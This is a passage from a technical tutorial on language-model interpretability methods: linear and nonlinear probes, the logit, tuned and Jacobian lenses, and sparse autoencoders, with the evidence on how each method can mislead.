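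Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the random network. These results suggested that the model tracks the board but does not store it along directions in its activations.

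In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels, marking each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at first layer measured (%) | Accuracy at best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
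| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

"Mine" means black on one move and white on the next. To convert "mine" to "black", a probe has to use whose turn it is to reverse the answer on every other move. A small MLP can do this, but a linear probe can't, because it only takes a weighted sum of its inputs. The nonlinear probe was probably doing this conversion itself.

The original linear result looks even weaker against Garg's baseline, which tracks who placed each disc and ignores every flip. This baseline is 80% accurate, compared with 74% for the linear black/white probe in that comparison. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovers 92% of the available range. Nanda and colleagues also tested these directions causally. They added them to the stream to change a disc's owner, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit cut the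 average number of errors from 2.7 to 0.1.

A linear probe can therefore fail because it was trained on the wrong labels. Legal moves in Othello depend on which discs are "mine" (the current player's) and which are "yours" (the opponent's), so the model needs that variable. According to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), linear probes on chess models also worked only with these labels. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found a related case in a Sudoku model. Probes for which digit fills each cell got no higher than 80%. The rules of Sudoku depend on whether a digit already appears in a given row, column or box, and probes for this were perfect in the middle layers.

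In the French example, a model might represent "the language I should answer in", which often but not always matches the language of the text. Labels like this are worth trying before anyone concludes that a feature is nonlinear or absent. But trying more labels raises the chance that one works by luck, so the best label needs a test on fresh data.

### Where a probe's score comes from

A probe's score depends on everything earlier layers wrote, so researchers can trace which earlier computations produced it. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues did this for four concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They replaced the MLP blocks with a trained substitute made of more interpretable features, a technique that later sections cover. For each prompt, they then traced which of these features raised the probe's score and which raised the score of the predicted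 next token.

Some probes relied on fairly crude evidence. Most of the toxicity signal came from two features in Gemma's first layer, one that fires on insults about people's intelligence and another that fires on swear words and slurs. The most informative feature for sentiment fired almost equally on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect the type of text rather than its sentiment.

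Palit and colleagues also removed the traced features from Gemma and measured the effect:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Predicted token changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% |
| Only in the token's trace | 101.8 | 100% |
| In both traces | 36.5 | 38% |

The paper concludes that representing a concept and choosing a token use separate circuits. That conclusion looks too strong given the last row, where removing the shared features lowers the toxicity score even more than removing the probe's own. For truthfulness, the shared features mattered about three times as much as those found only in the probe's trace. The results do show that much of what feeds a probe can have no effect on the next token, though it could still affect later ones.

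### Moving a probe to another layer

To test whether different layers represent a feature in the same way, researchers train a probe at one layer, freeze it, and run it on another layer's activations. Doing this for every pair of layers gives a grid of transfer scores.

The grids often show a block of later layers that share a direction. In Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues could already read preferences at layer 2, with a correlation of about 0.6. But the directions from layers 2–17 were nearly perpendicular to those from layers 29–59, and probes transferred poorly between the two groups. Probes from any layer from about 26 onwards worked well at the other layers in that range. In the eight-layer Sudoku model, probes from layers 1–3 failed at all later layers, while those from layers 4–7 transferred almost perfectly to each other's layers.

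Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, used difference of means to estimate directions for 17 concepts in 29 models. Across the layers around the point where a concept stands out most, the first and last directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.285. Estimation error can't explain this, because repeated estimates at a single layer would have a cosine similarity of about 0.97. Henry also notes that each layer's direction is estimated separately, so the measurements don't directly show a single feature rotating.

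A probe can fail to transfer for several reasons, and only some of them involve a change in the feature. The simplest is a shifted threshold. Kniazev and Fijalkow applied their Sudoku probes to later steps of the puzzle instead of later layers, and accuracy fell towards zero. But the AUC (the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one) stayed at 1.0, so the probes still ranked the cases perfectly and only the threshold was wrong.

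Other features can also move. In the earlier example, suppose French stays at (1, 0) in a later layer but formality moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, −0.8). The old logistic regression probe now outputs 0.8t + 0.96f, so formality outweighs French and accuracy drops to 50%. A new probe would find (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.28 with the old one. Comparing the two probes would suggest that French had rotated by 74 degrees, when it hadn't moved. The difference of means would be the same at both layers.

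Probes trained on the same labels can detect different properties at different layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes truth probes that were nearly perfect on simple statements from layer 4 onward. On statements containing "not", the probes from layers 4–10 got true and false almost exactly backwards, and only probes from the middle layers got them right. The early probes may have detected whether words like "Paris" and "France" go together, which indicates that a simple statement is true but that a negated one is false.

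A probe can also transfer successfully when the direction has changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes for harmful requests across related models rather than across layers. The direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on the original test set changed by less than 0.03.

It helps to train a fresh probe at the new layer and compare it with the transferred one:

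| Fresh probe | Transferred probe | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The directions are at least roughly aligned |
| Works | Low accuracy, high AUC | The threshold shifted |
| Works | Low AUC | The feature rotated, other features moved, or the probes detect different properties |
| Fails | Fails | The property is not linearly readable there under these labels |

In the third case, comparing the difference-of-means directions helps rule out interference from other features, and testing both probes on awkward cases such as negation shows whether they detect the same property. If the directions differ but the probes agree on those cases, the model probably represents the same property in a new direction. The later layer could have rotated the old feature or computed the property again from the text, and probing can't show which.

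## Reading a layer through the model's own vocabulary

A probe can only find a property that the researcher thought to label. A researcher who doesn't know what to look for can instead convert an activation into a ranked list of tokens, using the unembedding matrix that the model applies after its last layer. But training fits this matrix only to the last layer, so if the model stores "spider" along one direction at layer 20 and another at the end, the matrix will give the wrong words at layer 20. The three main tools for this conversion, called lenses, each handle the mismatch differently.

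### The logit lens

The logit lens ignores the mismatch. For an activation h, it calculates:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict next if every remaining layer added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026) tries this on Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the middle layers, the top tokens are bland continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

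The logit lens needs no training, but it works much better on some models than on others. It gives sensible results on GPT-2, while on GPT-Neo it lists extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that it fails entirely on some other models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects the mismatch by training a matrix A and a vector b for each layer so that softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b)) matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* tested this method on models with up to 20 billion weights and found it more predictive and reliable than the logit lens.

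But predicting the final output is a different goal from showing what a layer holds. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one prompt, the model reaches the answer "red" through the intermediate step "Mars". The tuned lens already ranked "red" first 38% of the way through the model and kept it there, while "Mars" appeared only lower down the list.

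In the first third of the model, the trained matrix A hardly changed anything. Without the vector b, the tuned lens gave nearly the same output as the logit lens, so its better predictions at those layers came from b, which is the same for every text.

### Computing the J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to identify which tokens a model would become more likely to output, now or later in the text, if a layer's activation changed slightly.

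A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, the number in row i and column j is how much entry i of the final vector changes per unit of change in entry j of the layer's vector. The J-lens uses an average Jacobian for each layer l:

J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

The average runs over positions t, over positions t′ at or after t, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The computation goes like this:

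1. Run the model on one prompt and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Pick one entry of the final vector, say entry 7, and add up its values over all positions.
3. Backpropagate from that sum. Backpropagation is the procedure that training uses to get derivatives, and one pass gives the effect of every entry of the stream, at every layer and position. Tokens can't affect earlier positions, so only the current and later ones contribute.
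4. Average these derivatives over positions. This gives row 7 of the matrix, for all layers at once.
5. Repeat for every other entry of the final vector. A stream with 5,000 entries needs 5,000 backward passes per prompt.
6. Average the matrices over all prompts.

Adding up positions in step 2, where the definition takes an average, only changes the overall scale of J_l, which the norm step removes. To read an activation, the lens calculates:

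softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. In practice, Gurnee and colleagues took derivatives of the second-to-last layer's output, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

To see what the matrix J_l does, suppose the stream has only two entries. A middle layer stores "spider" as (1, 0), later layers move it to (0, 1), and the unembedding scores "spider" by taking the dot product with (0, 1). Ignoring the norm step, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0 at the middle layer. Adding 0.1 to the first entry there raises the second entry of the final vector by 0.1, so J_l has a 1 in row 2, column 1 and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying (1, 0) by J_l gives (0, 1), which raises the score for "spider" to 1.

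The averaging matters because a single prompt mixes the general effects of the "spider" representation with effects specific to that text. In a question about legs, strengthening "spider" may raise the score of "eight". In most other texts it won't, but it will often make the word "spider" more likely somewhere in the text. On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" appears in the J-lens readout at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22–24, several layers before it appears in the logit lens.

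The J-lens also gives a direction for each token at each layer, which is that token's row of W_U J_l. Researchers can add or remove these directions, and a later section covers what these experiments show about reuse.

Fitting the lens is practical even for large models, because far fewer than 1,000 prompts are enough. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, describes using four prompts to fit a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion weights, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* offers ready-made lenses for Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen models.

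### Why regression and derivatives give different answers

The tuned lens is close to a regression, which finds the best linear prediction of one quantity from another. As the invited review explains, a regression predicts what the final layer will probably hold, given that this layer holds "spider". The prediction includes whatever later layers typically work out from "spider". A derivative measures only what changes if "spider" gets slightly stronger, which is usually too small a change to set off new computation.

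Suppose a later layer adds "eight" at full strength whenever the strength of "spider" is above 0.5, and "spider" is always either 0 or 1 in the data. A regression finds that "eight" rises by 1 when "spider" rises by 1, so a lens based on it would show "eight" at a layer that holds only "spider". But a small change in "spider", from 0 to 0.01 or from 1 to 1.01, doesn't change "eight". The derivative of "eight" with respect to "spider" is 0, so the J-lens shows only "spider".

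### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. They then checked how high each lens ranked that concept, and ran two other kinds of test:

| Test on Claude models | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the hidden concept | Best on all six sets | Second | Worst |
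| Effect on the output of removing the concept's direction, in multi-step questions | About twice that of the others | About half | About half |
| Matching the model's next-token prediction | Worst at most layers | In between | Best at every layer |

The J-lens did only modestly better than the logit lens on multi-step facts and on passages that hint at an unnamed idea. Its advantage was larger on the other four sets, which covered foreign-language prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens found almost nothing on the rhymes and the hinted ideas. In those two sets, the researchers read the activation at a line break or a full stop, where the next token gives little information about the concept.

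Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-lens's poor score in the last row of the table is expected. A lens that shows "Mars" at layer 20 will score badly at predicting "red".

The advantage also depends on depth. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, none of the lenses gave meaningful words. The J-lens began to find hidden concepts between about 38% and 58% of the way through, where the logit lens mostly failed. From about 62% the logit lens began to catch up, and in the last few layers all three lenses showed the predicted next token.

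It is less clear how much of the gain comes from counting future tokens. Some probably does, because at the token "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model has already retrieved "basketball", even though it is very unlikely to be the next word. The invited review looked at versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position and concluded that future tokens explain most of the gap, since these versions only mildly outperform the logit lens. But it notes that Gurnee and colleagues found the restricted version visibly better than the logit lens at earlier layers. The scores would not reflect this, because a concept that appears in an early layer is often still present in later layers, where the logit lens can find it too.

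In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, counting the combinations of layer and position where the hidden concept was among the top ten tokens. The full J-lens averaged 18.7, a version using only the current position 17.1, and a version using only later positions 15.0. Future tokens seem to matter less here than the review suggests, but Yan and colleagues didn't score the logit lens, so we can't tell what share of the J-lens's gain over it comes from future tokens.

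### The GPT-2 results

The clearest evidence against the J-lens comes from an amateur test on GPT-2. For 60 prompts, the tester compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own top next token. The J-lens ranked it lower at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, and the two lenses nearly tied at the remaining layer. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens's typical rank for that token was in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43.

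The tester's small sample of 30 sequences probably doesn't explain the J-lens's poor results. Refitting on 150 sequences changed almost nothing, and Gurnee and colleagues needed only ten prompts to beat both other lenses on Sonnet 4.5. Excluding the first 32 positions, where massive activations occur, from the fit improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but the J-lens still lost every comparison.

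The choice of metric better explains why the J-lens lost. Matching the next token is the one test on which Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst, so losing there is weak evidence about how well it finds hidden concepts. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. But the J-lens did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead too, and this counts against it more because the task is closer to its purpose, even though many of those tokens in ordinary text are words like "the" and "of" rather than the concepts it is meant to find.

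*Anthropic's J-Lens* found the same next-token weakness in GPT-2 medium, using 100 prompts, and traced it to a few directions that J_l amplifies about ten times too much. These directions favour grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J_l fixed the problem, and at layer 12 the corrected lens scored 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens. However, adding enough of the identity matrix turns any J-lens into the logit lens, so most of that recovery was guaranteed and only the small margin above 0.275 is evidence for the J-lens.

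Neither GPT-2 test checked for hidden concepts. *The Jacobian lens* checked for them in a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The test used the prompt sets from Gurnee and colleagues and a lens fitted on 100 prompts. A score of 1 means the lens always ranked the concept first at some layer.

| Prompt set | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
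| Multi-step facts | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Foreign-language prompts | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Hinted ideas | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Rhymes | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens did better than the other lens on all six, although the scores in the last two rows are so low that neither lens found much. Small size alone therefore can't explain the GPT-2 results.

Replications on larger models are mostly favourable. *JLence* used a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. In Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st at layers 8–10, while the logit lens ranked it below 50,000th through the middle layers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because "Paris" is the answer, and a lens that predicted the final output instead of reading the layer's current content would also rank it highly at early layers. The result in Gemma-2-9b is more convincing, because "France", an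 intermediate step, ranked close to "Paris" on the same test.

The invited review reports that the findings on foreign-language prompts and misspelled words replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B, but those on rhymes and arithmetic didn't, possibly because of experimental mistakes or because the model is weaker. On multi-step facts, swapping the hidden concept changed the output less than swapping the answer.

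On this evidence, the J-lens is the better choice for finding concepts in the middle layers of current models. The logit lens needs no training and is a good first check, especially in later layers. The tuned lens is best for measuring how early the model's prediction settles.

### What the mathematics adds

Two papers try to explain what the average derivative picks out. Yan and colleagues (August 2026) treat the rest of the model as a function f from a layer's activation to the average of the current and later final vectors. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), a known theorem gives:

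average derivative of f = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how quantities vary together. The right-hand side is the regression slope, so under this assumption the J-lens is a regression. The switch example shows why the assumption matters. Suppose the strength of "spider" followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the switch were a very steep ramp. The derivative would be zero at most strengths and huge near 0.5. Its average would be about 0.8, the same as the regression slope, so the J-lens would show "eight" too.

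Yan and colleagues measured the errors that arise in Qwen3-8B because real activations aren't Gaussian and real layers aren't linear. Both errors shrink towards the output, which would help explain why J-lens readouts are noisy in early layers. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect. Fitting the lens on only the strongest 20% of pairs raised their count of hidden concepts from 18.7 to 22.1, though it didn't help on multi-step facts.

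Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that the Gaussian assumption is too far from the truth, since massive activations make real distributions very lopsided. Their October paper needs no such assumption. For a direction v of length 1, they split the strength of the lens's response into three factors:

|J_l v| = a(v) · ρ_lag(v) · ρ_context(v)

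The first factor, a(v), is the average size of the effect that a nudge along v has on the final vectors. The other two, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how much of the effect remains after averaging over later positions (ρ_lag) and over different texts (ρ_context). If a direction raises "eight" by 1 in half of all texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, a(v) is 1 but ρ_context is 0, and the J-lens misses the direction completely.

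The J-lens should therefore favour features whose effect stays the same across tokens and texts, such as "this text is French", over features that change with almost every word, such as whether the current word is a noun. Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences, and the J-lens ranked the features in almost exactly the predicted order. They have not yet tested it on a real language model.

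Both papers suggest improvements. Ostrow and colleagues describe versions of the lens that pick out fast-changing features by weighting later positions with a wave instead of averaging them equally. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and computes a separate average for each, so effects that differ between kinds of text are less likely to cancel out.

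### How readouts mislead

A lens's most basic limit is that it can only list single tokens. When Sonnet 4.5 processed a text involving blackmail, the J-lens showed "black" and "ext", and for photosynthesis it showed "phot". A reader who doesn't already suspect the answer could easily miss these. Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this with a "template lens", which has a direction for each of about 12,700 common words, including "blackmail", made by averaging the activations just before that word. A readout also doesn't show how its words are related. If "France" and "China" appear in the same list, the model could be comparing them or confusing them.

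A bad lens can score well by predicting frequent tokens, because they are so often correct. In the GPT-2 test, the J-lens scored best at 7 of 11 layers when only the largest 1% of the entries of J_l were kept, but its top token took only nine different values over 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Counting the different top tokens reveals this problem, and so does using a control word. *Silent Dissent* (2026) counts how often a name's tokens appear in the top 100, then subtracts the rate for an unrelated name.

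In early layers, the J-lens mostly lists fragments and unrelated words, but those layers can still hold readable content. *R-Lens* modifies the method by treating some factors, such as the amount of rescaling before each block, as constants when derivatives pass back through the model. This stops errors from building up over many layers. In a question about the capital of the country sushi comes from, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the token "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 14. On most models, removing the R-lens directions also damaged the answers more than removing the J-lens directions, so the earlier words aren't just an artefact. On the smallest models, the R-lens readouts had no advantage over those of the J-lens.

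Apparent structure can also be an artefact of the calculation. In Gemma-4-31B, the final norm step shrinks some directions about 30 times more than others. *An Exploration of the J-Lens* found that leaving out this step made a few directions look hugely influential, although steering along them barely changed the output.

The last layers mislead in the opposite way, because the predicted next token crowds out everything else. Barez and colleagues give the useful range in Sonnet 4.5 as roughly 38–92% of the model's depth. Choosing the layer in advance is best, because 60 layers, 100 tokens and ten words per readout give 60,000 words to search, and some will look meaningful by chance. *U-Space* (2026) avoids this search by always reading at two-thirds of the model's depth.

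Finally, a lens can miss a feature that the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the J-lens's top ten. When they asked which part of speech came next, related words appeared at three positions in the same passage. If "French" is missing from a readout, the layer may still hold the feature, and a probe is a better way to test for it.

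## Splitting one layer's activations into features with sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks each activation into a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It doesn't need labels, as a probe does, and it isn't limited to listing words, as a lens is. Researchers call the entries latents and work out afterwards what each one stands for. A latent that fires on French text may be the model's "French" feature, but it may also be a by-product of how the SAE was trained.

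### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation h into a code z, a long list of numbers that are almost all zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its number in the code and adds up the results to rebuild h:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, and each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one latent. The language model stays frozen. Training feeds the SAE a huge number of activations from one place in the model and adjusts the two matrices and the constants b to minimise:

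loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes the numbers in the code towards zero, more strongly when λ is large. As Barez and colleagues explain, penalising the count of active latents would be more direct, but a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow. They add that the decoder directions usually have length 1 because otherwise the SAE could halve every number in the code and double every direction, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

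Suppose "French" lies along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "legal text" along (0, 0, 1). A French contract gives the activation (1.8, 2.4, 2), which is 3 units of French plus 2 of legal text. Two different dictionaries can rebuild it perfectly:

| Latents in the dictionary | Code | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "French" and "legal text" | 3 and 2 | 5λ |
| "French legal text" | 3.6 | 3.6λ |

The model in this example stores two separate features, but the penalty is lower for the combined latent. This difference causes several of the failures described below.

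### Ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If French is present at strength 3 and nothing else is active, the loss is (3 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the code gives 2.5. Newer SAEs avoid this shrinkage by changing which values survive:

- TopK keeps the k largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps an average of k values per token over a whole batch, so some tokens can use more than others. After training it switches to a fixed threshold, so that a token's code doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.
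- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and leaves any value above it unchanged.

The table applies each method to two tokens and four latents with perpendicular directions.

| Method | Token with values 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | Token with values 2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 with λ = 1 | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK with an average of 2 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
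| JumpReLU with all thresholds at 1 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK discards an activation of 3 on the first token and keeps one of 0.4 on the second. It is still the easiest method to set up, because k directly sets the number of active latents. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU gives the best reconstruction at a given sparsity but needs the most tuning, and that better reconstruction doesn't reliably make an SAE more useful.

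### Choosing a dictionary

Most readers won't need to train an SAE, because several companies and research groups have released full sets of them. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer and sub-layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models, with 32,000 to 128,000 latents per layer. Barez and colleagues list two more, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2.

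| Suite | Models | Sparsity method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | TopK |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | TopK with k = 50 or 100 |

The remaining choices are site, sparsity and width. The residual stream is the natural site for studying which features are present at a layer, since a feature such as "French" may come from any earlier layer. To study what an MLP block computes, researchers often use a transcoder, a related kind of dictionary covered in a later section.

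A sparser code is easier to interpret but loses more of the activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 latents. The one with about 38 active latents per token left 22.6% of the variance unexplained, and the one with about 76 left 18.6%. Doubling the number of active latents to interpret explained only about four more percentage points of the variance. The unexplained variance could still contain the feature someone is looking for.

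A wider dictionary rebuilds activations better and contains rarer features, but it also splits features more. No single width is correct, so it is worth trying at least two.

SAE codes at the first token are unreliable. The Gemma and Llama suites exclude special tokens, such as the start marker, from training, and Qwen-Scope filters out extremely large activations, so these SAEs were trained on very few of the massive activations that occur there.

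### Labelling a latent and checking the label

To label a latent, researchers run a lot of text through the model and collect the passages where the latent is most active. A language model reads these and writes a description, such as "French text". A second model call uses only the description to predict which new passages activate the latent, and the score is the share it classifies correctly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used up to 15 top passages per latent and a test set of 100 sequences, half of which activated the latent.

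A label can be wrong because the latent also fires on things the description leaves out. A "French" latent might respond to Spanish at half strength, and the top passages wouldn't show it. Random held-out text often misses such errors too. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens in total. A random sample may well contain neither, in which case the label "Socrates" gets a perfect score because the latent never fires on the sample.

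In their alternative, the judge ranks three passages with low, medium and high activation. They tried this on 80 artificial latents, comparing the correct description with one that reversed the medium and high cases. The correct description scored higher for all 80 latents with ranking, but for at most 22 with yes/no scoring.

The opposite error is a latent failing to fire on text that fits its label. Top passages can't reveal this because they only include text where the latent fired. To test for it in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model read 15 passages that activate a latent and write ten similar ones, then counted how many of the new passages activated it. They tested a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with excellent labelling scores, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23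 fired on a fifth or fewer.

Bad imitations don't explain much of this. Human raters couldn't distinguish 79% of the imitations that failed to activate a latent from its real passages, compared with 83% of the imitations that did activate it. The true failure rate could well be higher than 6%, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the latents they sampled. Those latents either fired too rarely or stopped firing when their own passages were shortened.

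Searching for latents that match a known concept also risks false positives, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) compared latents with artificial copies that keep the same correlations but have no real link to the label. Only about 25% of the 512 most active latents carried real information about sentiment.

For "French", a reasonable set of checks would include new French passages on unrelated topics, Spanish and Italian passages, and English passages about France.

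### Dead, split and absorbed latents

A dead latent never or almost never fires. Barez and colleagues put the share of dead latents at 10–50% in badly tuned SAEs, but this problem is now mostly solved. Korznikov and colleagues found 0.1% dead latents in their trained SAEs, and the Qwen Team reports a negligible number in almost all of theirs, after adding a loss term aimed at dead latents. The share depends on the cut-off, however. Barez and colleagues suggest treating latents that fire on fewer than 0.01% of tokens as dead, while Korznikov and colleagues used a cut-off 100 times lower. The higher cut-off could exclude a useful latent for a rare name.

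Splitting happens when one latent in a narrow dictionary becomes several in a wider one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) that split into three latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting can be recognized by a group of latents in the wider dictionary whose directions all resemble the direction of one latent in the narrow dictionary.

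The amount of splitting found depends on how similar directions must be to count as a split, so a single rate wouldn't mean much. The likely effects of splitting are easier to measure. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, the share of latents that Tian and colleagues had to exclude from their test rose from 51% at 65,000 latents to 79% at a million. Among the remaining latents, those in wider dictionaries fired less reliably on similar text.

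Absorption makes a general latent fail to fire on some inputs it should cover. Barez and colleagues describe a "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on the word "short", because a separate "short" latent fires there and already includes part of the "starts with S" direction. As with the French contract, the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. Researchers can detect absorption by training a probe for "starts with S" and looking for words where the probe responds strongly and the latent doesn't, while another active latent points in the probe's direction. The 6% figure from Tian and colleagues gives a rough idea of scale, but it counts latents that are unreliable for any reason, not just absorption.

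Zhang and Wang describe a related failure they call sharding, where several latents write nearly the same direction in different contexts. In a dictionary for the small model Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The two latents fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Their decoder directions still have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either to the residual stream raised the probability of the same test word.

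If a dictionary has one latent for French in contracts and another for French in dialogue, researchers studying reuse may count two features even though later layers read a single direction. Deleting one latent would then leave French intact in the other context. Comparing the latents' decoder directions before the experiment would reveal the problem.

### Different seeds give different dictionaries

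A random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. If an SAE recovered the model's own features, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched latents between the two SAEs and counted a match as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries with 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents, and two with 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42%.

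The share of latents found in only one dictionary fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained, and was still about 35% with nine seeds for Pythia. Some of these latents had good labels, including one for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, so a single training run probably misses real patterns. Overlap between seeds was lower for wider dictionaries, and higher for L1 dictionaries than for TopK ones.

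In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained with 96 seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most latents reappeared in almost all of them and a smaller group in almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionaries were narrower (16,000 latents) and the test was easier, since it compared only decoder directions.

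Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing random sets of stable latents did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions than removing random sets of unstable ones. The unstable sets were four times as large, to make up for those latents firing less often. Labels for the unstable latents mentioned fragments of words 39% of the time, against 11% for the stable ones.

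Retraining with a few seeds is therefore a useful filter, though it takes a lot of compute for large models, and users of released dictionaries usually can't apply it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope dictionaries started from the same seed, so similar latents at neighbouring layers may partly reflect that shared seed.

### Are latents the model's own units?

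In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use two experiments to argue against some researchers' hope that a wide enough SAE would list a model's true features. In the first, they took latents from a wide dictionary for GPT-2 and added them one at a time to a narrower one. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so the narrow dictionary had been missing information. Others made it worse because they repeated information it already had.

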